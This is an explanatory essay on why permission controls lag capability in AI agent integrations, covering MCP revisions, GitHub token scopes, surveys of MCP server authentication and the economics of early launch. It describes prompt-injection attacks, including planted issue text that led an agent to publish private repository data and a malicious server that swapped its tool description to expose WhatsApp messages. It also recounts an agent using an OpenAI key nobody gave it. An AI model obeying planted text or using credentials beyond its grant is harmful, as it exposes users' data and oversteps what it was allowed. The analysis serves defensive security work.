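# Why permission controls lag capability in AI agent integrations

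## How an AI agent gets access to accounts and tools

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. A tool is one operation the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. Most useful tools act on a service that someone else runs, such as a mailbox, a code host, or a payment account. To use that service, the agent needs an integration, which is a connection that includes the tools and the credential that opens the account. The platform is the company or project whose agent product or protocol others connect to. The integrator is the developer who connects a particular service to that product or protocol.

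Agents in many integrations now find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic published in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a service's tools to agents over MCP. The US National Security Agency's guidance for organisations adopting MCP, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that the protocol's use has grown faster than its security model has developed.

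### From a request to a checked token

A user might ask an agent to summarise the open issues in a GitHub repository. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in project folders (repositories) and discuss bugs and requests in threads (issues). The user's application sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model produces a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here the repository's owner and name. It never contacts GitHub itself. In the chain that the NSA describes, a client library inside the application turns this text into an MCP message and routes it to the MCP server, which matches it to the right tool.

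The tool then sends a web request to GitHub with an access token, a string that gives anyone who presents it certain rights at a service. GitHub checks the token and returns the issues. These go back through the chain into the model's context, the text the model uses to work out its next step.

GitHub's check combines authentication, which establishes who is calling, with authorization, which decides what that caller may do. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate the two because they fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular action. They argue that a system should authorize each tool call separately, because otherwise one broad credential at the start lets through everything that follows.

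Neither part of the check covers the task, because an ordinary token doesn't record what the user asked for. If the token permits a change to the code, GitHub makes the change, whether the user wanted it or the model misread the request. Protection at this point depends on which rights the token leaves out. This is the reason for the principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the rights its task needs. Rights beyond those are called over-privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a complication specific to agents: the service fixes the agent's authority when it issues the credential, and the part of the agent that plans the work cannot see how much authority it has.

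### An OAuth grant, step by step

Before OAuth, a user who wanted an application to act on their account with another service had to give it their password. The application could then do anything the user could until the password changed. The user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. The OAuth standard replaced this arrangement. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a user's photos. The photo site issues the printing service a token for the photos, so the service never learns the password.

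Scopes are the named limits on what such a token may do, such as reading mail but not sending it. On GitHub, as GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* sets out the process, a grant runs like this:

1. The integrator registers an application with GitHub and receives an identifier and a secret.
2. The application sends the user's browser to GitHub's authorization page, with the identifier and a list of the scopes it requests.
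3. GitHub establishes who the user is and displays the scopes. The user accepts or declines.
4. If the user accepts, GitHub sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code, which expires after ten minutes.
5. The application exchanges the code, together with its secret, for an access token. GitHub's reply lists the scopes the token carries.
6. The application attaches the token to each request, and GitHub checks it each time.

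The user is not involved after step 3. From then on, the token stands in for the user's consent, possibly for a long time, because the integrator has to opt in to tokens that expire. Those tokens expire after eight hours and are renewed automatically with the same scopes.

Consent can also accumulate. Suppose a user approves one scope for an application and later approves another. If the application then requests access without naming a scope, GitHub skips the consent page and issues a token with both scopes.

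### Who decides how broad the access is

The service first decides which permissions an application can request. OAuth leaves the names and meanings of these permissions, called scopes, entirely to the service, and GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* shows how coarse they can be. The scope "repo" grants full read and write access to code in public and private repositories. It also lets an application manage invitations, webhooks (automatic notices to other systems), and an organisation's projects and team memberships. The narrower "public_repo" still includes write access. A token with no scope can read public information, so it would pass GitHub's check for our user if the repository is public. If the repository is private, no listed scope lets an application read the code or issues without also letting it change them, so an integrator who wants only to read has to request "repo". GitHub advises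 integrators to build a GitHub App instead, a newer kind of connection with finer permissions, short-lived tokens and a choice of repositories.

The integrator chooses which of the service's scopes to request, either all at the outset or a few at a time. The user then approves or refuses the request. OAuth allows a service to grant less access than the application requested, and GitHub warns developers that users may grant fewer scopes and that their software should handle this. But users cannot grant access narrower than the scopes the service offers.

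Platform defaults matter most when nobody else has chosen an agent's permissions. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an MCP server should name the scopes it needs when it rejects a client that has no token. If it names none, the client should request every scope the server advertises. The advertised list is meant to be minimal, with more scopes requested as needed, but each server's developer decides what to include, and listing every scope makes full access the default request.

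The protocol handles the "on demand" part through step-up authorization. When a token lacks a scope, the server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope, and the client asks the user to approve a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one. This is a sensible way to start with narrow access, provided the client supports it. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor did not, so the user had to log out completely and consent again to widen a grant. This is a single bug report about one version of one product, but it shows how a gap in a client can make a broad grant more convenient, even when the service and the protocol both allow a narrow one at the start.

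Narrow access requires extra code and causes failed calls and interruptions from the start. Broad access avoids these problems, but if something goes wrong later, the loss may fall on someone who had no say in the choice.

### One repository, about forty tools

A user may never see an OAuth consent page, because authorization is optional in MCP and a server that runs on the user's own computer is supposed to take its credential from the local environment. For GitHub, that credential is usually a personal access token, which the user creates in GitHub's settings and pastes into a configuration file, so the user, rather than the integrator, chooses its permissions. In mid-2025, GitHub's setup instructions advised people to "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". The instructions for a later version, 1.4.0, list "repo" under the heading "Minimum scopes".

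GitHub offers two types of personal token. Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that an agent can use with the older "classic" type and the "repo" scope, including 16 that can write. The token covers every repository the user can reach. In their example, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool applied to every repository, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, about 800 of which could change something. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two of these combinations, both read-only.

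The newer "fine-grained" token would have been close to the right fit. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a user can limit such a token to selected repositories and set separate permissions for each kind of data. The token could then have read issues in one repository and changed nothing, although, like all fine-grained tokens, it could still have read every public repository on the site. The agent would have seen the same tools as before. According to GitHub (2026), the MCP server hides tools that a classic token cannot use, but for a fine-grained token it shows the full list and relies on GitHub to refuse calls that exceed the token's permissions.

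If the user then asks the agent to fix a failing build, the token won't let it change the code. The next task may involve another repository. The user can edit the token, create a new one for each job (GitHub allows 50 in all), or create one broad token to avoid adjusting permissions for every task.

Some tasks cannot be done with a narrow token at all. GitHub lists several that its fine-grained tokens still do not support, including contributing to a public repository where the user is not a member, working across several organisations at once, and calling the Checks API, an interface for the results of automated builds and tests. A user who asks an agent about a failing build could run into the last of these limits.

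### Planted text and the 2025 demonstration

Over-privilege matters more because agents sometimes follow instructions that did not come from their users. In prompt injection, an agent reads text in material such as a web page or an issue and wrongly follows it as an instruction. The language model receives this material and the user's request as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization. It is a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own legitimate rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them. The service's check passes because the token is genuine and its scope covers the call.

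On 26 May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a demonstration of how an agent can leak private data. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to an agent through GitHub's MCP server. They then planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, where anyone can open one. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues, the agent read the planted instructions, fetched material from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed code change on the public one, where any visitor could read it. The material included the names of private projects, the owner's plans to move abroad and the owner's salary.

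The attack did not require breaking into any system. The application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs reports that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then newly released, and the planted text was relatively simple. The firm found no flaw in the MCP server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone.

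Invariant Labs sells tools that monitor and restrict agents, and it staged this attack on its own accounts, so the attack is evidence that such attacks are possible, but not of how often they happen. The mechanism is not in dispute. A few months later, GitHub (2025) described how public content can trick agents into pasting credentials into tool calls, and introduced a check for leaked secrets in calls that involve public repositories. Parkinson and colleagues, academics who propose a scheme of their own, judge that a fine-grained token limited to read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. The agent would still have read the planted text, but it could not have opened a private repository or published anything on GitHub.

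In December 2025 GitHub (2025) added further protections, including a filter for hidden text, a "lockdown mode" against untrusted content, and a setting that exposes only the individual tools a user names. The sample configuration for this setting names two tools, one for reading files and one for reading issues. The setting limits which tools the agent can use but doesn't change what the token allows. With a classic token that has the "repo" scope, the file-reading tool can still fetch files from every private repository the user can access, and an agent that also has an email integration, for example, has another way to send them out.

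### Permission lag

Permission lag means that an agent can act on a service before controls can limit it, or in ways those controls don't cover. Sometimes nobody has built a control that allows the action a task needs while forbidding the rest. In other cases, the control exists but isn't used.

Permission controls can lag capability because they don't exist yet or because integrations don't commonly use them. To measure each lag, let *a* be the date when agents can first perform an action at a service, *c* the date when a control that could limit the action becomes available, and *u* the date when integrations commonly use that control. The lag from missing controls is *c* − *a*, or zero if the control came first. The lag from unused controls runs from the later of *a* and *c* until *u*.

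The GitHub case has both forms of delay. The NSA blames it on a lack of granular authorization controls, which is only partly right. GitHub (2022) opened fine-grained tokens to all its users in October 2022, about 25 months before MCP existed and 31 months before the demonstration. For reading issues in one's own repository, the first lag is therefore zero and the whole delay is of the second form. That delay had not ended by version 1.4.0 of the MCP server, which still listed "repo" under "Minimum scopes". For the tasks that fine-grained tokens cannot do, *c* has yet to arrive. There were more such tasks at launch, when the new tokens did not work at all with GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces.

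The distinction matters because a missing control needs engineering, mostly by the service, while an unused one needs somebody to change a default, an instruction or an incentive. The failing build fits neither case neatly, because GitHub's controls could express the right permission for each of the user's two tasks separately, but no single fixed token is right for both. Parkinson and colleagues propose lending an agent extra rights for minutes at a time and withdrawing them automatically. Their design is so far a model with a simulated example, and it is not yet known whether agents would finish their work under it.

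## How far permissions have lagged in practice

GitHub had narrow tokens before MCP existed, so the delay there was in using them. MCP's first revision, by contrast, let agents call tools but gave developers no shared way to limit who could call them. The maintainers have added the missing parts in stages, and they name each revision after its date, so the delay is easy to measure.

An MCP connection to an outside service can involve two credentials. The client may need one before the MCP server will run any tools, and the server may need another, such as a GitHub token, to access the service. MCP's authorization rules cover the client's credential, while the service determines what the server's token allows. If a server requires no credential from its callers and holds a powerful token, every caller can use that token through the server.

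### What each revision added

The 5 November 2024 revision of the Model Context Protocol had no authorization framework. Its *Overview* (2024) left authentication and authorization outside the core specification, invited readers to help design them, and allowed clients and servers to agree on their own methods. A developer could protect a server that way, but a client written by someone else would not support the server's login method.

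Almost all the first sample servers used broad credentials that never expired, as Skverer (2025) recalls in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a survey by the security vendor Astrix. The GitHub sample accepted classic personal tokens, and the Postgres database sample used a plain username and password. The official samples later improved, but Skverer reports that thousands of developers had copied the pattern.

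On 26 March 2025 the maintainers added an authorization framework that follows OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft revision of OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists it first. A remote server could now reject a caller who had no token and direct the user to a login and consent page, in steps that any compliant client could follow. The same revision introduced labels that let developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. A label can help a client decide when to warn the user, but it doesn't restrict what the tool's token permits.

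The 18 June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) classified MCP servers as OAuth "resource servers". A resource server checks tokens, while an authorization server, which may be a separate system, logs users in and issues the tokens. The revision also requires clients to use Resource Indicators (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). A client requesting a token names the MCP server the token is for, and any other server must refuse it. If a user connects an agent to a calendar server and, unknowingly, to a malicious one, a token that the agent sends to the malicious server will not work at the calendar server. The requirement does not limit what a token permits at the server it was issued for.

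On 25 November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a procedure for keeping scopes narrow, incremental scope consent, which is the basis of step-up authorization.

The revision of 28 July 2026 dealt mainly with confusion between authorization servers. An agent connected to ten MCP servers may have to use ten login systems, and an attacker can try to pass off a response from one as coming from another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client to compare the issuer named in a response with the one it recorded at the start, and forbids it to reuse its own login details with a different authorization server. The issuer check has a gap, because authorization servers are only advised to name themselves. If one neither does so nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check.

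The July revision also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register automatically with an authorization server. Developers found this convenient because users connect many applications that a server's operator has never heard of. The preferred replacement, already recommended in November 2025, is a web page that describes the client and its permitted return addresses. The page's address is the client's identifier, and the authorization server fetches the page to check it. The maintainers keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, so automatic registration will remain in the protocol until July 2027 or later.

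MCP's maintainers were mostly fitting existing controls to a protocol that people were already using. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new authorization concept among them. Resource Indicators were published as a standard in 2020, five years before MCP required them. But the standard that tells a client which authorization server to use dates only from 2025, and the replacement for automatic registration is still a draft.

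### The delay in days

| Revision | Main change to authorization | Days since the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None; developers choose their own methods | 0 |
| 26 March 2025 | Shared framework using OAuth 2.1 | 141 |
| 18 June 2025 | Tokens tied to one MCP server | 225 |
| 25 November 2025 | Scopes requested step by step | 385 |
| 28 July 2026 | Issuer checks; automatic registration deprecated | 630 |

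If *a* is the date of the first revision, the lag from missing controls, *c* − *a*, is 141 days for any shared framework and 385 days for step-by-step scopes. Both figures describe the standard, and individual products could be faster or slower. A careful developer could have restricted a server on the first day, and services such as GitHub enforced the limits on their own tokens throughout. Products could also lag longer than the standard, because a procedure in the specification has no effect until both clients and servers support it. The user who reported that Cursor lacked step-up consent did so in 2026, after the protocol had included it.

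For some kinds of work, permissions still lag. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, says that MCP's authorization assumes a person who approves access in a browser. That does not suit an agent that works overnight in a data centre, or one that needs to give a helper agent only part of its authority. The maintainers already offer companies an optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, but list standard ways to identify agents and delegate narrower authority as future work. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) has since announced a move to two releases a year, so a proposal that misses one release may wait about six months for the next.

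### Authorization is still optional

The Model Context Protocol's authorization page for the July 2026 revision still labels authorization "OPTIONAL", so a server that asks for no token complies with the protocol. The first framework, in March 2025, used the same word (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the June 2025 revision kept it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), a brief from the month before the July 2026 release, reported that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", but the published text does not.

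MCP's authorization framework is optional, but a developer who adopts it must use an authorization server that implements OAuth 2.1. It is therefore easy to mistake OAuth 2.1 for a requirement of MCP as a whole.

MCP's authorization rules are stricter about protecting tokens than about limiting what they permit. Specifications distinguish "must", which allows no exception, from "should", which allows one for a good reason. An MCP server must refuse tokens meant for another server, and a client must send its token with every request. These rules mostly protect a token from theft or misdirection. The rules on how much a token permits are only recommendations. Servers should name the scopes they need, and clients should request only the scopes necessary for what they intend to do. A developer can therefore follow every compulsory rule and still issue each user one token that permits everything.

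The July revision also created new work for developers. Servers no longer keep a session for each client. To keep information between calls, a server gives the client a handle, which the client sends back later as an ordinary argument. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, warns that attackers could alter the information clients now hold to access data without authorization, SC Media reports. Developers therefore have to make servers check that each handle belongs to the caller presenting it.

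### The defence that MCP began on the user's own computer

The late start has a reasonable defence. MCP's designers mainly had in mind a setup in which the user's application starts the MCP server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. A login page between two programs that belong to the same person would have added little. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the operating system already isolates such programs, so strangers on the internet cannot reach them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise connects the missing requirements with MCP's origins as a tool for local integration.

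The first revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already worked over the web. MCP's March 2025 changelog describes a new HTTP transport that replaced an older one, so developers could put MCP servers online before the protocol had a standard way to authorize their callers.

A local server runs with the user's rights, so unless something confines it, it can open any file the user can. If its configuration contains a GitHub token, it can also reach beyond the user's machine to every repository the token covers. The operating system can identify which user the program belongs to, but not which of that user's rights the task needs. The defence therefore explains why the first revision had no login procedure, but not why the sample servers accepted such broad tokens.

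### The NSA's judgement

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, between the fourth and fifth revisions. It compares MCP with early web protocols, whose loose specifications gave developers freedom but left them unsure what safe use required. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations omit authentication. Those that include it often don't distinguish callers who may only read from those who may also create, change or delete. MCP itself gives clients and servers no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect.

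The agency also describes a weakness that a narrow first approval would not fix. After a user approves a server, its operator can often change what the server does or which data it uses without asking again. In one demonstration, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description, which the user approved at installation. After the second use, the server replaced it with a description the user had not approved, which manipulated the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages.

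The guidance gives no counts for its "many" and "often", and most of its examples are researchers' demonstrations. Its broader judgement that adoption outpaced security has some independent support. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. The maintainers published no new revision during that growth until 28 July. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but a fourfold rise in seven months is hard to explain without a large increase in use.

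The July revision addressed only part of the criticism. It strengthened the checks on where tokens and responses come from, but it left authorization optional and left the distinction between reading and writing to each server's developers.

### What Zhou and colleagues found on the public internet

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, published the largest survey of live MCP servers. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the public internet, to find 28,715 addresses that resembled MCP servers. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

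Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) required a static token or key, a fixed string that works until somebody changes it. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

The 40.55% figure is probably less alarming than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They did find one serious exception, a company's internal customer database that its operator had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers do not give the size of their sample, so readers cannot estimate from this case how many of the 3,233 open servers expose something valuable. A harmless server may also become sensitive later. The NSA gives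 the hypothetical example of a weather tool that a developer deploys without restrictions and later adapts to handle sensitive information about the people or assets at a location.

The survey also counts network addresses rather than products. The researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely and discarded 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of the same deployment. The full set of 7,973 probably contains many duplicates too, which could shift the percentages in either direction.

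Within those limits, the survey gives a rough measure of how long an available control goes unused. In May 2026, about 14 months after MCP gained an OAuth framework, 30% of the live servers in the survey used OAuth. Even if one leaves out the open servers, generously assuming that none of them needed protection, the share is only 51%.

### Flaws in the servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether servers with OAuth had implemented it correctly. Their method only worked on servers that let new clients register automatically, which reduced the 2,428 to 1,118. After excluding duplicates and servers they couldn't test because of failed connections, company access rules or other obstacles, they had 119 left. All 119 had at least one confirmed flaw, with 325 flaws in total.

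The commonest flaw, in 114 of the servers, allows the following attack:

1. The attacker registers a client and gives a web address under the attacker's control as the place to send users after they approve access.
2. The authorization server accepts the address without question and returns a genuine client identifier.
3. The attacker uses the identifier to build a link to the real authorization page and persuades the victim to open it.
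4. The victim logs in and approves the request.
5. The authorization server sends the temporary code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for an access token.

In 72 servers, the consent page did not show the return address, so users could not notice if it was wrong. Of the 119 servers, 81 did not require a safeguard called PKCE, including 51 of the 72 with the incomplete consent page. With PKCE, the client creates a one-time secret and at first sends only a value derived from it. It must then send the secret itself to collect the token, so a thief who intercepts only the temporary code cannot use it. If the server accepts requests without PKCE, the stolen code may be enough to collect the token.

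The researchers tested with their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. Nine of the vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

The result does not generalize to all MCP servers. The 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey, and the researchers chose them because they allowed automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs. OAuth is also often faulty outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, in which 97 failed to address at least one known threat. In that study, attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the 119 MCP servers. The two groups and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but most OAuth systems that anyone has tested carefully have had at least one flaw.

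The July 2026 deprecation of automatic registration directly addresses the most common flaw, though existing servers can keep the feature for now. These flaws make a token easier to steal but don't broaden its access, so the damage a thief can do depends on the token's scopes.

### Padilla's audit and the 91.8% figure

An audit published in August 2026 appears to show a much worse situation. Padilla, an independent security researcher, searched eleven sources, including lists of MCP servers, code repositories and internet scans. In four runs between 15 and 24 July, Padilla confirmed 640 distinct live servers. Of the 414 that Padilla tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

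This figure cannot be generalized to all MCP servers, because Padilla's scanner excluded any server that answered the opening message with an authentication error. Well-protected servers often return that error, so the scan left out many of the servers most likely to use OAuth.

Some of the 380 servers without OAuth still ask for a fixed token or key, although Padilla at one point writes of a "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers". In the vulnerabilities that Padilla reported to developers, these fixed tokens were often predictable or empty, so they offered little protection. The third run gives a better count of open servers and is the only run for which Padilla recorded one. In that run, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use tools without any credential.

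That is well below the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found, even though Padilla's selection should have raised the share of open servers. The two studies may have reached quite different sets of servers. Some servers may also show their list of tools to anyone but require a credential to use them. The measured share of open servers depends heavily on where researchers look and what they count as open.

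Padilla also found that many servers are short-lived. Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 had disappeared three days later, which fits with the tests and demonstrations that Zhou and colleagues saw. The servers that Padilla rated critical lasted longer, with only 9 of 41 gone. A single scan counts an open server that exists for an afternoon the same as one that runs for months, although the first presents less risk.

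Padilla blames defaults more than careless developers. According to Padilla, the easiest way to build a working remote server from MCP's starter kit leaves it without authentication, and popular hosting platforms will put it on the public internet without requiring any. Padilla recommends turning authentication on by default, so that developers would have to deliberately switch it off.

### Astrix's survey of open-source servers

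The Astrix survey, from October 2025, examined published code projects instead of live servers. Skverer and colleagues collected the README files (introductory instructions) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the credentials each described. About 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials whose type the model could not determine.

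The headline figure of more than 5,200 servers may be too high. Skverer reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real MCP server, and that the collection covered about 19% of an estimated 20,000 servers on GitHub, which would be about 3,800. The search favoured projects with many GitHub stars, and instructions do not show how people configure a server in practice. Astrix also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells software that manages such credentials and released a tool for the problem along with the survey. The largest technical weakness is that a quarter of the servers were unclassified. If all of them used OAuth, the OAuth share would be about 35%, though nothing suggests that they all did.

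### Why the OAuth figures differ

| Survey | Servers it covered | Credential it examined | Share using OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers on the public internet | The one a client shows to the MCP server | 30.45% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, excluding those that answered with a login error | The one a client shows to the MCP server | 8.2% |
| Skverer | 5,205 GitHub repositories, judged by their instructions | The one the MCP server uses at the service behind it | 8.5% |

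The last two percentages are almost the same, but only by coincidence. Padilla examined the client's access to the MCP server, while Skverer examined the server's access to the service behind it. For example, a company might run a remote MCP server for its project tracker. Employees log in to the server through OAuth, and the server uses one fixed key to reach the tracker. Zhou and colleagues would correctly count it as an OAuth server, and Skverer would correctly count it under static credentials.

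Zhou and colleagues and Padilla both examined the same part of the connection, but Padilla excluded servers that returned login errors, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Zhou's 30.45% is the better estimate for servers on the public internet. It doesn't cover servers inside company networks, or those that run on users' own computers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. The GitHub server with a personal token in a configuration file runs on the user's own computer, so an internet scan won't find it.

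### Few studies measure how broad the access is

All three surveys provide more information about authentication than about the breadth of access. To measure over-privilege, a researcher has to know which rights a token carries and which of them the task needs. An outside scan can show whether a server requires a token, but not what the server's own token permits at GitHub or in a mailbox, or what the user's task is. Testing the tools on real accounts would reveal more, but Zhou and colleagues avoided it because it could expose or change somebody's data.

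Skverer's team tried to separate tools that only read from tools that write or reach sensitive resources. Their language model could not do this reliably from the instructions, and they concluded that it would take an analysis of the code. Padilla came closer by counting tools that run commands on the server's machine. Across the 640 confirmed servers, 687 tools advertised this ability with no authentication requirement. Such access is very broad, since a caller may be able to do anything on that machine that the server program can. Padilla inferred the ability from the tools' names and descriptions and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands, so the figure doesn't measure how much damage each tool would allow.

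None of the surveys counted how many servers request scopes step by step or how many clients can handle such requests. The protocol has included this procedure since November 2025, but the date *u* by which integrations commonly use it is unknown.

A credential's type does not show how much access it grants. A GitHub token with the broad "repo" scope, if obtained through OAuth, would raise the OAuth share in Skverer's survey. A fine-grained personal token limited to one repository's issues would count among the static credentials that the survey treats as a security risk.

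## Why platforms compete on access before permissions

The first MCP sample server for GitHub accepted broad tokens even though narrower ones already existed. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described the same pattern in operating systems in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. A company building a platform can have sound commercial reasons to leave security until later.

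### Anderson's argument

The argument starts from three features of information markets. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, which economists call a network effect. The first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies almost nothing, so competition on price alone would push the price towards zero. Users also find it expensive to switch, because their files, habits and other software depend on the product they already have. Anderson cites a result from network economics that a vendor's customer base should be worth the total cost of moving those customers to a competitor.

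All three features favour firms that are already large, so these markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. A firm with a small early lead can go on to win most of the market, and a better product that arrives later may never catch up.

A platform also needs developers, because people choose it partly for the software it runs. Once developers expected the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first. The extra software led more people to buy PCs, which attracted more developers. Anderson concludes that successful platforms court developers even more than they court users.

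An operating system that forces every application to work within narrow rights makes every application harder to write, so for a platform trying to attract developers, mandatory security "would subtract value". Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights or needed dangerously powerful services, which often made the controls irrelevant. A platform can also attract developers by moving work from them to users, even if the users cannot do it properly.

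Anderson therefore regards "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as rational in many such markets, not a moral failing. Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that once a platform has captured its market, it tends to add too much security, because controls can also lock customers in. If they are right, the restrictions that agent platforms eventually add may suit the platform better than the user.

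Anderson supports the argument with examples and economic reasoning, but does not measure how much of a market a platform loses through a given delay. The argument also assumes that the platform avoids most of the losses from weak security. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) model software vendors, hackers and users, and in their model a large network gives attackers more reason to look for flaws. The growth that makes an early launch valuable therefore also increases the losses from weak security.

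### A formal model of selling first and fixing later

In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2003), Arora, Caulkins and Telang modelled a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. They published a later version as *Research Note—Sell First, Fix Later* (2006).

Their main assumption is that a patch costs about the same to write whether a thousand people install it or a million, whereas a carmaker pays to repair each car it recalls. The larger the market, the more a vendor gains from each dollar it spends on patching, so it has a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it once more people are using it. Patching and early release also reinforce each other, since a firm that patches well can risk entering the market sooner.

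Contrary to its title, the 2003 paper concludes that a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This is probably because customers benefit from having the software sooner, but the monopolist cannot charge them for all of that benefit. With a competitor in the model, the firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would, releases a first version with more bugs, and spends more on patches.

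The model therefore supports Anderson's account of competition, but it doesn't show that an early, flawed release is bad for customers. They may prefer using a buggy program for six months to having no program during that time. If the bugs also harm people who never chose the product, the best release date for society is later.

Narrowing an agent's access can break every task that relied on the wider access, whereas fixing a crash takes nothing away from anyone. Integrators then have to rewrite code, and users have to approve new requests. This work grows with the number of users, contrary to the model's main assumption. Postponing fixes is therefore riskier for permissions than for ordinary defects, and a platform that plans to narrow access after launch may be unable to do so.

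### An invented example of launch timing

Suppose, using invented figures, that a market for agents will be worth $100 million in profit to the platforms that share it. A platform can launch now with broad access and win 60% of the market, or spend three months building scoped permissions and win 25%. Broad access adds $50 million in expected losses from leaked data, fraud and deleted files. The platform bears a tenth of those losses, and its users and other people bear the rest.

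Waiting costs the platform $35 million in profit (60 − 25) and saves it $5 million in losses, so it launches now. To find out what would change its mind, let λ be the share of the losses that the platform bears, the internalised share. It waits only if

λ × 50 > 35, or λ > 0.7.

It would have to bear more than 70% of the losses, seven times its actual share. The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

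| Change to the example | Profit lost by waiting ($ million) | Losses avoided by waiting ($ million) | Platform waits if it bears more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 50 | 70% |
| A late launch wins 50% of the market | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Broad access adds $200 million in losses | 35 | 200 | 17.5% |
| Broad access adds $30 million in losses | 35 | 30 | No share is enough |
| All platforms wait; the platform keeps 60% of a market now worth $95 million | 3 | 50 | 6% |

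The last row matters most for policy. Most of the cost of waiting comes from falling behind a rival, and very little comes from the delay itself. If every platform had to wait the same three months, this one would lose only $3 million, and the tenth of the losses it already bears would be enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Most of the $35 million goes to other platforms, which win the customers this one gives up, so it is not a loss to society. But if those platforms also launch with broad access, their customers will still suffer much of the $50 million in losses. A platform that waits alone may therefore lose $35 million and protect few people.

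### OpenClaw's first months

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released it in November 2025, and it had several earlier names.

Steinberger says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* (2026) that he built the first version, which passed WhatsApp messages to a coding agent, in an hour. On a trip to Marrakesh, he sent it a voice message, although he had written no code to handle audio. The agent identified the file's format, converted it, found an OpenAI key on his machine, used the key to get the recording transcribed, and replied. Steinberger says the idea clicked for him then. The episode is also a clear case of over-privilege, since the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose. With narrow permissions,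 it would have told him that it couldn't read the file.

Steinberger then put the agent in a public Discord chat. He had not yet built a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, so the agent's only protection was an instruction to listen only to him. Strangers tried to hack it and watched him work, and he says that was when other people saw the appeal.

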